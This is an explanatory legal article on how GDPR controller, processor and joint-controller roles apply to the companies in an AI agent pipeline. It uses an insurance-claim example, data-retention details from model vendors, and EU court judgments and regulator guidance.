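# Controller and Processor Duties When AI Agents Send Personal Data to Model Vendors

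## What happens to personal data when an AI agent runs?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to reach a goal in several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can also look up a record, search the web or send an email, and the model's output determines which action comes next. Organisations use agents for office work such as customer service and claims handling, so agents handle many names, messages and records about people. Few organisations run the whole system themselves. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and other companies may host the surrounding software or supply the services the agent uses.

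In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with information about people. It has applied since May 2018, before agents of this kind existed. It puts most duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and fewer on companies that work on that organisation's instructions. With agents, it can be hard to tell which of these roles a company has. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists this problem first among the new risks in its Tech Futures report on agentic AI. The ICO also found that an agent's design and architecture affect how data protection law applies, so the legal analysis has to start from which data go where.

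### One insurance claim, step by step

A travel insurer in the EU uses an AI agent to prepare claims. A customer fell ill with dengue fever on holiday in Thailand, missed her flight home and paid for extra hotel nights. She emails the insurer, mentions the friend who stayed with her, and attaches a medical certificate from a doctor in Phuket.

The insurer is the deployer, meaning the organisation that runs the agent for its own ends. The model vendor is the company that runs the model. Between them sits the agent framework, software that links the model to tools and memory and runs the steps of the task. The claim then goes through the following steps:

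1. The email arrives, and the framework starts a new run.
2. The framework assembles a prompt, which is everything the model will read. It contains the insurer's instructions, the email, the certificate and the customer's record from the insurer's database.
3. The framework sends the prompt to the vendor, whose servers run the model and return a reply. The reply may be text for a person, or a request to use a tool.
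4. The framework carries out the request. A tool is any service the agent can call, such as a database, a search engine or an email account. To check the missed flight, the framework queries the airline's booking system, so the names of both travellers go to yet another company.
5. The framework adds the tool's result to the prompt and sends it to the vendor again. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the work is done.
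6. A claims handler at the insurer reads the draft decision and approves it, and the agent emails the claimant.
7. The framework saves a short note on the case to memory, where later runs can find it.

The whole chain is called the agent pipeline. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish regulator AEPD notes that a deployer can run all the parts on its own machines, buy them all from outside, or mix the two. It also explains that a language model has no memory of its own, so developers add memory as a separate component. When people speak of an agent "learning" from past cases, they usually mean this memory. Training is a different operation that changes the model's parameters, and none of the seven steps requires it.

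For a first analysis, the AEPD recommends imagining that an office assistant or an outside agency is doing the same job. A human claims handler would read the same certificate and query the same airline, but she would not send the certificate to another company each time she moved to the next question, as the agent does.

### How often the certificate travels

The repetition comes from the way vendors offer their models. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the company's standard interface is stateless, which means it keeps nothing of the conversation between requests, so the developer sends the full history each time. If the claim takes six model calls, each call after the first repeats everything from the earlier calls and adds something new.

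| Model call | New material in the prompt | Times sent by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, email, medical certificate, customer record | 6 |
| 2 | Policy terms | 5 |
| 3 | Airline booking for both travellers | 4 |
| 4 | The customer's earlier claims | 3 |
| 5 | The claims handler's approval | 2 |
| 6 | Confirmation that the email went out | 1 |

The medical certificate goes to the vendor six times. In general, material that enters at call *k* of an *n*-call run is sent *n* − *k* + 1 times. The six batches in the table add up to 21 transmissions, compared with six if each batch were sent only once. This total excludes the model's own replies, which also go back to the vendor with every later call.

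Real runs also consist mostly of input. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to the company's tool for recording what agents do, gives figures for one task. A main agent and two subagents, which are helpers that take over part of the work, made 11 model calls and 10 tool calls in 97 seconds. Vendors measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Of the 252,468 tokens in this task, 249,769 were input, so the models received more than 90 times as much text as they produced. The main agent made six of the model calls, with about 21,000 input tokens per call. The figures do not separate repeated text from new text, but this imbalance is to be expected when every call includes the history. Subagents can also increase the number of calls. If the insurer's agent handed the certificate to a subagent that made two calls of its own, the insurer's total would rise from six to eight.

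The insurer can send the certificate less often if the vendor stores the conversation history. It then sends the document once, and later requests refer back to it. OpenAI offers this, although the model still processes the earlier input at every call and OpenAI still bills for it. In effect, this replaces five transmissions with a stored copy at the vendor. Google's *Interactions API* stores the history by default, but developers can choose the stateless method. Anthropic's default is stateless. It offers stored conversations as an option, still in beta, and deletes them no more than an hour after their last use.

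The insurer can also drop the certificate after the first call and keep only what the claim needs, perhaps the dates and the fact that the customer was unfit to fly. This reduces how often the certificate is sent and how many copies are stored. However, Anthropic tells developers to send the model's earlier replies back unchanged, so if the first reply mentions dengue fever, later calls will still include the diagnosis.

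### Where copies remain

After the insurer pays the claimant, copies of parts of her email may remain in many places. Most of these copies come from default settings that someone at the insurer would have to notice and change.

The model vendor's systems store personal data in several places. OpenAI says it keeps abuse-detection logs for most of its interfaces by default, and these may contain prompts and responses. Its Responses API also saves response data for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Conversation objects, and files uploaded without an expiry date, stay until someone deletes them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except with certain models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which it requires 30 days of retention. Vendors also cache the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a long prompt,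 to avoid recomputing them at every call. These numbers are not readable text, but they are derived from the prompt, including any personal data in it. OpenAI may keep them, encrypted, for up to 24 hours, while Anthropic holds them in memory for a set period.

Traces are step-by-step records that developers use to find out why an agent went wrong. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* describes tracing in the company's Agents SDK, a framework that the deployer runs as its own code. Tracing is on by default in normal server use, and each trace includes the model calls, tool calls and tool outputs, which can be inspected in OpenAI's dashboard. In the SDK's public code on GitHub, the setting that includes potentially sensitive inputs and outputs in traces was also on by default. An insurer could therefore run the framework itself and still have the record of each claim on OpenAI's servers.

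Many companies also use an outside monitoring service, such as Sentry. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy*, the company's agent integrations collect prompts, model responses and the results of tool calls by default. Before version 3.0, Sentry's software treated this content as personal information and left it out unless the developer asked for it. A routine upgrade could therefore start sending medical certificates to Sentry without anyone at the insurer having decided to do so.

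The framework keeps its own copy of the data so that an agent can resume after an interruption. LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, can save a snapshot of the agent's state at each step, and LangChain's Agent Server does this automatically. If the state includes the certificate, the snapshots will too. Developers can often choose where to store this history. Those using OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, can keep it in their own database or in storage that OpenAI hosts. When an employee runs an agent on a laptop, the copy may be stored there. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps plain-text transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default.

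Vendors now offer to run the framework too. In September 2026, OpenAI launched a service in which it runs the framework while the customer chooses where the agent's code runs (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). The insurer then sends the certificate once, and the repeated calls take place inside OpenAI. The service stores the state of each session so that work can continue later. OpenAI says the service does not support zero data retention, even if customers run the agent's code on their own machines. Zero data retention is a contractual setting under which the vendor stores no inputs or outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Managed Agents, keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts the agents itself. When a customer deletes an OpenAI session, it disappears from the interface, but OpenAI may take longer to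 physically erase the data.

Agent memory tends to be kept longer than the other data from a run, since it is meant for later use. LangChain's *Persistence* distinguishes short-term memory, which belongs to one conversation, from long-term stores that later conversations can use. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted version in which several agents can share memory files, with a log of every change and the option of going back to earlier versions. If the note on our claim reads "hospitalised with dengue fever, paid in full" and an employee later deletes the illness, it may remain in the file's history until someone redacts that too. Anthropic also offers a memory tool that stores the notes on the insurer's side, so the insurer decides how long to keep them. The AEPD says the deployer should first ask whether the memory needs personal data about past customers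 at all.

Finally, every tool keeps its own records. The airline's system will probably log a query about two passengers. OpenAI warns that data sent to outside tool servers falls under the retention policies of the companies that run them.

In one plausible arrangement, the insurer runs OpenAI's SDK on its own servers, uses the Responses API with default settings, monitors the agent with a current version of Sentry, and keeps session history and memory in its own database. The certificate, or information from it, may then be stored in eight places: three at the insurer (the mailbox, the session history and the memory note), four at OpenAI (the abuse logs, the saved responses, the traces and, briefly, the cache), and one at Sentry.

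### Whose data the agent handles

The file contains more personal data about the claimant than about anyone else: her contact details, policy, payments, travel and health. It also contains data about three other people.

Her friend may have no contract with the insurer and may not know that a claim exists, but the pipeline still processes her name, her booking and the fact that she was looking after a sick companion in Phuket on certain dates. The certificate shows the doctor's name, clinic and signature, which the GDPR protects even though they concern a person's professional life. The logs also hold data about the claims handler, such as her username, her corrections and when she approved each draft. The AEPD warns that such logs can turn into "hyper-surveillance" of staff.

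An agent with wide access will bring in data about even more people. A search for earlier claims could return other customers with similar names, and an email thread may mention relatives. The AEPD points out that when several departments use the same model, its logs hold prompts from all of them, which makes it easier to build a profile of a person and makes a leak more serious. This is more concerning when an outside company holds the logs.

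### The GDPR's vocabulary

Personal data are any information relating to a living person who is identified or identifiable. That person is called the data subject, and our claim involves at least four data subjects. Processing means almost anything done with the data, including collecting, reading, sending, storing and deleting them. Each of the six transmissions is therefore processing, and so is keeping a log, even if nobody reads it. The certificate also contains special category data, which include information on health, religion, sexuality and similar matters. Article 9 prohibits processing these data unless an exception applies.

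The remaining terms describe who answers for what:

- The controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. For the handling of the claim, that is the insurer.
- Joint controllers are two or more parties that make those decisions together.
- A processor is a separate party that processes personal data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. Article 28 requires a contract between the two, the data processing agreement.
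- A sub-processor is a processor that another processor engages, for instance a cloud company from which the model vendor rents servers.

A company can hold different roles for different uses of data; the next section explains the legal test. Two more terms matter when a company wants to use the data for more than handling the claim. Purpose limitation prohibits whoever collects data for stated purposes from further processing them in a way incompatible with those purposes. Legitimate interests, in Article 6(1)(f), is a legal basis for processing data without consent. It requires a lawful interest, processing that is necessary for it, and a balance against the data subject's rights.

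Each EU country has at least one regulator, a public authority that enforces these rules. The regulators agree on common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

### When the GDPR reaches vendors outside the EU

Under Article 3(1), the GDPR applies to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. Our insurer is established in the EU, so the regulation covers its handling of the claim even if the model vendor, like many, has its headquarters in the United States and every model call runs in Virginia. The rule applies regardless of the data subjects' nationality or location, so the doctor in Phuket has the same protection as the claimant.

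The same paragraph applies to processors. If a US vendor has an Irish subsidiary and processes the claim in the context of that subsidiary's activities, the vendor is directly subject to the GDPR.

Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers companies with no establishment in the EU when they process data about people in the EU and the processing relates to offering those people goods or services, paid or free, or to monitoring their behaviour there. In its guidelines on territorial scope, finalised in 2019, the EDPB looks at whether a processor's work relates to the controller's offer, so the processor need not offer those people anything itself. On that reading, a vendor with no European office that processes claims for an insurer selling policies to people in the EU falls under the GDPR for that work, even if the vendor sells only to businesses.

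The GDPR will still not apply directly to some vendors, for example when the people whose data they process are all outside the EU. Even then, the insurer must bind the vendor by contract under Article 28 and follow the GDPR's rules on sending data abroad.

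## How does the law tell a controller from a processor?

Under the GDPR, a company's role depends on what it decides about the data. Article 4(7) defines a controller as the party that determines the "purposes and means" of processing, or why and how it takes place. Article 4(8) defines a processor as a party that processes personal data on a controller's behalf. Under Article 26, parties that determine purposes and means together are joint controllers. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts to determine purposes and means itself counts as a controller for that processing.

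Most duties follow from these definitions. The controller needs a legal basis for the processing and must be able to prove it follows the GDPR's principles. A processor works under the controller's legal basis and mainly has to follow the controller's instructions, although it has some duties of its own, such as keeping the data secure. A supplier may therefore prefer to call itself a processor, but it cannot simply choose the role.

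### Why the contract does not settle the matter

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021) interprets these articles in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR*. The EDPB treats the two roles as functional concepts, meaning they depend on what a company actually does in a particular situation. It starts by asking why the processing is taking place and who decided that it should.

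Sometimes legislation determines who the controller is. If a statute obliges municipalities to pay welfare benefits, each municipality is the controller of the data it needs for the payments, even if the statute never uses the word "controller". In other cases, a familiar role indicates the controller. An employer is normally the controller for data about its staff, and an insurer for data about its customers. If neither legislation nor a familiar role settles the question, the answer depends on all the relevant facts about who influenced the processing.

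Regulators treat the contract as evidence and can follow it if it describes the arrangement accurately. But a company that in fact decides why and how to process data is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. *Responsibility for GDPR compliance* recounts the case of SWIFT, which runs the messaging network that banks use for international payments. SWIFT presented itself as a processor, but in 2006 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, found that it had taken on responsibilities beyond those of a processor and was a controller.

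A company can also start as a genuine processor and become a controller. The EDPB gives the example of a marketing firm that runs advertising for a client under a contract that calls it a processor, then uses the client's customer database to develop its own business. Under Article 28(10), the firm becomes a controller for this additional use. It has also broken the law, because a processor may not go beyond its instructions. A supplier that has no purpose of its own for the data remains a processor, even though it is paid for its services.

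### Which decisions a processor may make

Every supplier decides something about how it works. If each such decision made it a controller, there would be hardly any processors. The EDPB therefore divides the means of processing into two groups. Only the controller may decide on the essential means:

- which personal data to process
- whose data to process
- how long to process them
- who may have access to them

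The controller may leave the non-essential means to the processor. These are practical matters, such as the choice of hardware or software and the details of security. The controller must decide the essential means itself, because they are closely tied to the purpose and largely determine whether the processing is lawful, necessary and proportionate. If the insurer stores its claim files with an outside company, the storage company can decide which servers to use, but the insurer has to decide whether the medical certificate belongs in the file and when to delete it.

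The controller always decides the purpose of the processing. It must also decide the essential means, but it can leave the non-essential means to others. It still needs full information about those non-essential means, because it remains responsible for security.

The EDPB's examples show how this works for ordinary services:

| Service | What the provider decides | Provider's role |
|---|---|---|
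| Payroll company that follows an employer's detailed instructions | Its software, and which of its own staff have access | Processor |
| Bank that pays the salaries | Which data it needs and how long it keeps them | Controller |
| Hosting company that stores an employer's encrypted files | How to run its servers | Processor |
| Taxi firm whose booking platform takes passengers' names | Which data it collects and how long it keeps them | Controller |
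| Law firm that represents a client in a dispute | Which information to use and how to use it | Controller |

The taxi firm and the payroll company both receive names at a client's request, but the taxi firm's client is buying a ride, and the firm designed its booking platform for its own transport business. The EDPB accepts that a company can be a processor even if it does not sell data processing as such. An IT support company, for example, is a processor if its work inevitably gives it regular access to the client's personal data.

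The line between essential and non-essential means is not always clear. Who may see the data is an essential matter, but the payroll company may decide for itself which of its employees have access. A decision about encryption can likewise be a security detail and also determine whether the supplier's staff can read the files. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for a better distinction in its *Response to EDPB consultation on draft Guidelines*.

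### When the customer cannot negotiate

Suppose the insurer's storage company is a large cloud provider that offers every customer the same service on the same terms. The insurer can accept those terms or choose another provider. The provider seems to have decided nearly everything, perhaps including the storage period, which is one of the essential means.

In an almost identical case, the EDPB still regards the customer as the controller, because the customer decided to use the provider to process data for the customer's own purposes. Even if the provider wrote the contract, it is a processor as long as it stores the data solely on its customers' behalf, follows their instructions and has no purposes of its own.

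However, the EDPB expects the customer to make a real decision. The provider must describe the service in detail, and the customer must actively approve how the provider will process the data and request changes if necessary. The provider cannot later change the essential elements without the customer's approval, and publishing new terms on a website is not enough. In another of the EDPB's examples, a municipality that uses a worldwide cloud service for its schools must ensure that the provider follows the municipality's instructions on storage periods and deletion, whatever the standard service offers.

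A large provider may refuse such requests. According to the EDPB, weak bargaining power does not excuse a customer for agreeing to unlawful terms, and a customer that freely accepts the terms and uses the service takes on full responsibility for complying with the GDPR. In practice, the customer may only be able to decide whether to use the service at all.

### Five judgments on joint control

Parties can become joint controllers by taking a common decision or by taking separate decisions that converge. Decisions converge when they complement each other and the processing could not take place in that form without both parties. Passing data on does not by itself create joint control. If a travel agency sends a customer's details to an airline and a hotel to make a booking, the EDPB regards all three as separate controllers, each for its own business. If the three companies set up a shared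 booking platform and agree which data to store and who may see them, they are joint controllers for that platform.

The idea of converging decisions comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Three of the court's five main judgments on controllers applied the directive that preceded the GDPR, but they remain relevant because the GDPR kept the same definition of a controller.

*Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16) concerned a German education company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook used cookies to collect data about the page's visitors and gave the company anonymous statistics about them, free of charge and on non-negotiable terms. In 2011 the regional regulator ordered the company to deactivate the page because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The company replied that it had not commissioned the processing and had no influence over it. The Court of Justice of the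 European Union rejected this argument (*The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible*, 2018). It held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook because it took part in determining the purposes and means of the processing. By setting parameters such as its target audience, the company could request statistics on visitors' age, occupation and shopping habits. The court added that using someone else's platform did not release the company from its obligations.

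As the EDPB explains, the Court held in *Jehovah's Witnesses* (C-25/17), also from 2018, that a religious community was a joint controller with its members of the personal data they processed when they preached from door to door. The community organised and coordinated the preaching, which served its aims, and it knew in general terms that members processed data for this purpose. It did not matter whether the community could see the data or had given written instructions about them.

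*Fashion ID* (C-40/17) concerned an online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. A German consumer association sued because the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive's *CJEU ruling on websites using Facebook 'Like' buttons* (2019), the button did this whether or not visitors clicked on it or had a Facebook account. The Court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook. According to *Fashion ID GmbH & Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, the shop had "decisive influence" because the data could not have been sent if it had not installed the button. Both companies also benefited, the shop because the button made its goods more visible on Facebook. But the shop was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

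*IAB Europe* (C-604/22) applied the reasoning to an organisation that wrote rules for others. IAB Europe, an association of digital advertising companies, created a framework that members use to record, in a string of characters, whether an internet user has consented to the use of their data. In 2022 the Belgian regulator found that the string was personal data and that IAB Europe was a joint controller for the strings and for later processing based on them. The association appealed, and the Belgian court referred questions to the Court of Justice. *CJEU Case C-604/22 / Judgment* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2024) reproduces the answer. An association that issues binding technical rules and detailed rules on storing and sharing the strings is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes, even without direct access to the data. However, its responsibility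 does not automatically extend to what websites and other companies later do with users' preferences to target advertising.

*Russmedia* (C-492/23) is the most recent of the five. In 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, falsely claiming that a woman offered sexual services. It showed her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but it had already appeared on other websites. One Romanian court awarded her €7,000, a second found that Russmedia was merely a host, and a third referred the case to the Court of Justice.

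The Court held that Russmedia was a joint controller with the advertiser. Woods (2025) gives the main reasons in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*. Russmedia published the data for commercial purposes that went beyond serving the advertiser, and its terms of use allowed it to copy, modify and distribute the content and transfer it to partners. It also allowed anonymous advertisements and set the parameters for their distribution. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025), an operator like Russmedia must identify advertisements with sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies.

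The Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had reached a different conclusion. According to an analysis on LexBlog, he concluded that only the advertiser determined the purpose of the advertisement, and that Russmedia was a processor for the sensitive data in it.

### How far a controller's responsibility reaches

The test applies to decisions about particular processing, so a company can have a different role in each operation. An email provider is normally a controller for the traffic and billing data it needs to run its service, but not for the personal data inside the messages it transmits. *Fashion ID* applied the same approach to a chain of operations, with the shop responsible for the transmission and Facebook alone for what followed. The EDPB warns against dividing a chain too finely, because operations that look separate may together pursue a joint purpose with jointly chosen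 means. The companies involved may then be joint controllers for the whole set. This matters for agent pipelines, where many companies handle the same data within minutes.

A company can also be a controller, alone or jointly, without ever seeing the data. If a company hires a market researcher, tells it what to ask and receives only statistics, the company is the controller and the researcher is its processor, because the company decided that the processing should take place and what information to collect. An organisation therefore cannot avoid responsibility by having a supplier hold all the personal data.

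Joint controllers can bear unequal responsibility because they may take part at different stages and to different degrees. A regulator or court therefore has to assess each party's share on the facts. Article 26 requires them to agree openly on who does what, for example who informs people about the processing and who answers their requests. But this agreement does not bind the data subject, who can exercise her rights against any of the joint controllers.

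Joint controllers must also make the essence of their agreement available to data subjects, and a case now before the Court of Justice concerns how. According to PPC Land's *German court asks CJEU* (2026), a debt collection association complained that a lawyer's profile page on the legal directory anwalt.de did not set out the essence of his joint arrangement. The Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf referred the case on 24 February 2026. *Transparency question for joint data controllers lands at EU top court* (Lauwereys, July 2026) reports that the directory provided the details only on request. The answer could determine whether companies have to publish such information without being asked.

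### Does the test suit powerful suppliers?

The division between controllers and processors assumes that one party gives instructions and the other follows them. This assumption fits many technology services poorly, because the supplier designs the processing and thousands of customers use it as it is. In their consultation response, *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how technology providers influence purposes and means, especially where power is clearly imbalanced.

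The cloud storage example shows why this is a problem. If the facts decide, a supplier that chose how long to keep the data and who receives them chose essential means. The customer may have approved those choices only by clicking to accept terms it could not change. Treating that click as the real decision comes close to the formalism that the functional test rejects.

The EDPB's guidelines treat choosing a tool for one's own purposes as a decision on means. They rely on *Fashion ID*, where the shop had decided to install a button it had not designed. That choice is a good reason to hold the customer responsible, because otherwise a company could escape its duties by buying a standard product.

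But the reply does not show that the supplier is only a processor. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Fashion ID*, the customer became a controller alongside Facebook, which had a purpose of its own, improving its advertising business. Under the EDPB's approach, a supplier without such a purpose can design almost the whole service and remain a processor if customers formally approve the essential means. For customers in a weak bargaining position, the EDPB suggests standard contractual clauses adopted by the European Commission or a regulator. These may help rebalance the negotiation, but they do not give the customer any more influence over how the service works.

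Another possibility is to treat more suppliers as joint controllers. In a 2026 piece on AI agents, the law firm Bristows suggests that this could give developers, deployers and intermediaries each a share of the responsibility. It adds, half in jest, that nobody would then have to decide who is in control. Bristows also believes that regulators and courts tend to assign control to the party best able to protect people, which will often be the developer. The judgments only partly support that view. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Fashion ID*, the Court extended responsibility to the smaller party, and in *IAB Europe* and *Russmedia* it still required the more powerful party to have purposes of its own.

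A central question is therefore what counts as the supplier's own purpose, and *Russmedia* leaves part of it open. Woods points out that many online services have terms as broad as Russmedia's. She reads the Court's reasons as alternatives, any one of which might be enough to make a platform a controller. But she finds it unclear how many of them a service must meet, and whether narrower terms of use would have changed the result.

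## Which role does each company in an agent pipeline hold?

An AI agent cannot be a controller or a processor, because the GDPR gives those roles only to people and organisations. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, classes agents as "means" of processing and says that using one is not a purpose in itself. An insurer's purpose, for example, is to settle claims, whether a person or an agent prepares them. The UK regulator, the ICO, likewise says in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, that an agent is not a legal entity, even if organisations try to blame it for errors.

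The AEPD treats an agent's degree of autonomy as a design decision that the controller makes, so the insurer remains responsible even if the model chose to send the certificate to a particular tool. The options range from an agent that only makes proposals to one that acts while a person watches. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control what an agent does, but they do control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO also says that a company that lets an agent run its advertising campaigns remains responsible for the personal data involved.

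These texts show how two regulators read the law, but they do not bind a court. The January report expressly says it is neither "guidance" nor "formal regulatory expectations", as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes. Firmer rules may follow in the UK. On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents that asked, among other questions, who counts as the controller. It closed on 20 November, and the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

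Both regulators leave responsibility with organisations, but an agent pipeline contains several of them.

### Six cases from the Spanish regulator

The AEPD applies its comparison with a human assistant to each supplier, then adds any processing that happens only because of the digital components, such as a language model's logs. If the agent runs entirely on the controller's own machines, there is no other company to classify. The insurer could come close by downloading a model and running it itself, but its agent would still have to contact the airline. Most agents use outside services, and the AEPD describes six situations.

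Some services receive no personal data. To reimburse a hotel bill in Thai baht, the insurer's agent requests the exchange rate for a certain date from a currency service. The currency service has no role under the GDPR, as long as it cannot link the request to a particular user through a login, a cookie or a search history.

A service may also receive text that contains no personal data but be able to identify the sender. Suppose the agent asks an online research service to explain a clause in the insurer's standard policy, and the service saves the exchange under the claims handler's login so that she can return to it later. The saved history is personal data about the claims handler, even though the clause is not. The AEPD treats such a service as a processor because the service links the request to her only to provide what the insurer asked for.

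In the third situation, which is the most common in our pipeline, the agent sends personal data to a service that needs it to perform the task. If the certificate is in Thai, a translation service has to read it. The model vendor also reads it, along with the email and the customer's record. The AEPD classifies both kinds of service as processors.

The agent can also bring in data from a public register or another company's records. The AEPD then treats the company using the agent and the holder of the records as two controllers, for example when an agent asks a car rental agency for billing information about an employee. The airline in our claim is in the same position as the rental agency, since it keeps bookings for its own transport business and the insurer decides why it needs a copy. The AEPD treats the lawfulness of access as a separate matter, so this does not settle whether the airline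 may answer the query.

When an agent sends personal data to a third party for that party's own use, the AEPD assesses the relationship as if there were no agent. In its example, a healthcare provider's agent sends treatment costs to an insurer, and the provider and the insurer are both controllers. So if our claimant had fallen ill in Lisbon and the hospital had billed the insurer directly, the hospital and the insurer would be separate controllers, even if each used an agent to handle the bill. The bank that pays the claimant is also a controller.

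Finally, the insurer may buy a finished claims agent from a specialist company. The AEPD regards that company as a processor for both customer and staff data. The insurer keeps all its obligations and must also examine the chain of sub-processors, which will usually include the model vendor.

The comparison with human work makes most of these answers easy to find. But the AEPD calls the translation service, the model vendor and the specialist company processors assuming they use the data only for the insurer's task. It warns that a supplier may also use the data for purposes unrelated to the controller's, such as retraining models or security, though it says some of these uses may be lawful. None of its six situations involves joint controllers.

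A company's role therefore has to be assessed separately for each use of the data. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* asked organisations how they separate their processing activities when they assess their roles, and acknowledged that this may be harder in AI supply chains than in simpler settings. The EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, likewise calls for a case-by-case analysis of each organisation that helps to build a training dataset.

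### From the deployer to the tools

The table below applies the functional test to each layer of the insurer's pipeline. The usual roles apply when suppliers use the data only to provide their services.

| Layer | Usual role | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the insurer) | Controller | It handles claims for another insurer, on that insurer's instructions: processor |
| Framework as downloaded code | No role for the publisher | The code sends prompts or traces to the publisher: processor, or controller if the publisher uses them for itself |
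| Hosted framework | Processor | The host uses sessions or memory to improve its own product: controller for that use |
| Tracing service | Processor | It studies customers' traces for its own benefit: controller for that use |
| Model router | Processor | It decides for itself which companies receive the data: possibly controller |
| Model vendor, when it answers prompts | Processor | It trains its models on the prompts for its own purposes: controller for the training |
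| Model vendor, when it monitors for abuse | Unsettled, but probably controller | It monitors only to protect the insurer, on the insurer's instructions: processor |
| Tool that works on data for the insurer, such as a translation service | Processor | It keeps the data for its own business: controller for that use |
| Tool with a business of its own, such as an airline or a bank | Controller | It merely runs a system for the insurer: processor |

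The insurer remains the controller even if it buys every component from someone else. The AEPD expects it to document the data flows and to name the third parties involved in each system and their roles. Contracts alone will not give it enough information for this. In its advertising report, the ICO wants organisations to obtain evidence about a supplier's data sources, purposes and controls rather than rely on labels or contractual assurances.

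A company that publishes a framework as code does not become a processor when the insurer runs that code on its own servers. The GDPR regulates what people do with personal data, and the publisher never receives any. Recital 78 encourages software makers to consider data protection when they design products, but imposes no duty on them. The insurer's use of LangGraph therefore does not by itself give LangChain a role in the claim. OpenAI's Agents SDK is different if the insurer leaves tracing on, because the traces then go to OpenAI. In a single claim, OpenAI could have no role as the publisher of the code, be a processor for the traces and the model's answers, and be a controller for its abuse monitoring.

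A hosted framework usually receives more data than the model vendor does, since it may store the results of every tool call and the memory from earlier claims. Its host is normally a processor. But if the host used that memory to combine lessons from many insurers' claims and improve the agent it sells to all of them, the host would be a controller for that use, because it would be using the data for its own product. Insurers that agreed to pool their claims in this way might be joint controllers with the host, like the travel companies in the EDPB's example that set up a shared booking platform.

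A model vendor's role can depend on who contracts with it, even when the certificate travels between the same servers. If a start-up hosts the framework and buys model calls from Anthropic, Anthropic is normally the start-up's sub-processor. If the insurer has its own contract with Anthropic and connects that account to the start-up's framework, Anthropic is more likely to be a second processor working directly for the insurer.

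Tracing services and model routers are easy to overlook because they perform no visible part of the task. A company that stores traces for debugging is normally a processor, as is a company that hosts the claim files.

A model router forwards each request to one of several models, for example the cheapest one available. The insurer has to decide who may access the data, because that is one of the essential means of processing. If the insurer approves three model vendors and the router picks among them, the router stays within its instructions. If the router may pass the certificate to any vendor that joins its marketplace, it makes a decision that the insurer should make. A regulator could then treat the router as a controller, although this is an inference from the EDPB's general test and not a settled rule.

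Roles vary most among the companies that provide the agent's tools. The providers of the insurer's cloud-based customer database and email service work on its behalf and are processors, while the airline and the bank run their own businesses and are controllers. A search company can be either. If the agent searches for "dengue fever fit to fly" together with the claimant's name, a search company that answers under a business contract and uses the query for nothing else is a processor. A public search engine that keeps the query to improve its own results is a controller for that use.

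An agent with access to the open web may also find tools that nobody at the insurer has assessed. It could upload the certificate to a free translation website whose terms let the operator keep the text. The operator would then be a controller for its own use of the certificate. Because the insurer let the agent use such tools, it would be responsible for disclosing health data to the operator.

The AEPD also warns that an agent might accept a contract or give consent on a user's behalf, creating a new relationship between that user and another controller. In its view, such a relationship can be legitimate if the user knows who the other controller is and there is some control over the agent's consents. To prevent unexpected relationships, the agent's controller can configure it to call only selected services.

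### Abuse monitoring by the model vendor

Model vendors check prompts and answers for misuse, such as attempts to write malware, and may keep records for this purpose. Whether a vendor does this as a processor or a controller matters more than most other questions in the table, because it affects ordinary business customers who have never agreed to let vendors train models on their data.

The vendor could reasonably count as a processor. Article 32 of the GDPR requires processors to keep personal data secure, and a security measure does not normally turn a supplier into a controller. If a criminal used the insurer's stolen login to extract claim files, monitoring might reveal the theft, and the insurer could instruct the vendor to watch for it.

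However, abuse monitoring usually goes further, because the vendor enforces its own usage policy, decides what counts as a violation, and chooses how long to keep the evidence and which of its staff may read it. The insurer may be unable to refuse the monitoring. It may even be the suspect, in which case it is hard to see how the vendor could be investigating on the insurer's behalf. The AEPD does not assign a role to abuse monitoring, but it lists security alongside retraining among the purposes that may be unrelated to the controller's. The better view is that the vendor is a processor when it protects the insurer's data and a controller when it enforces its own usage policy.

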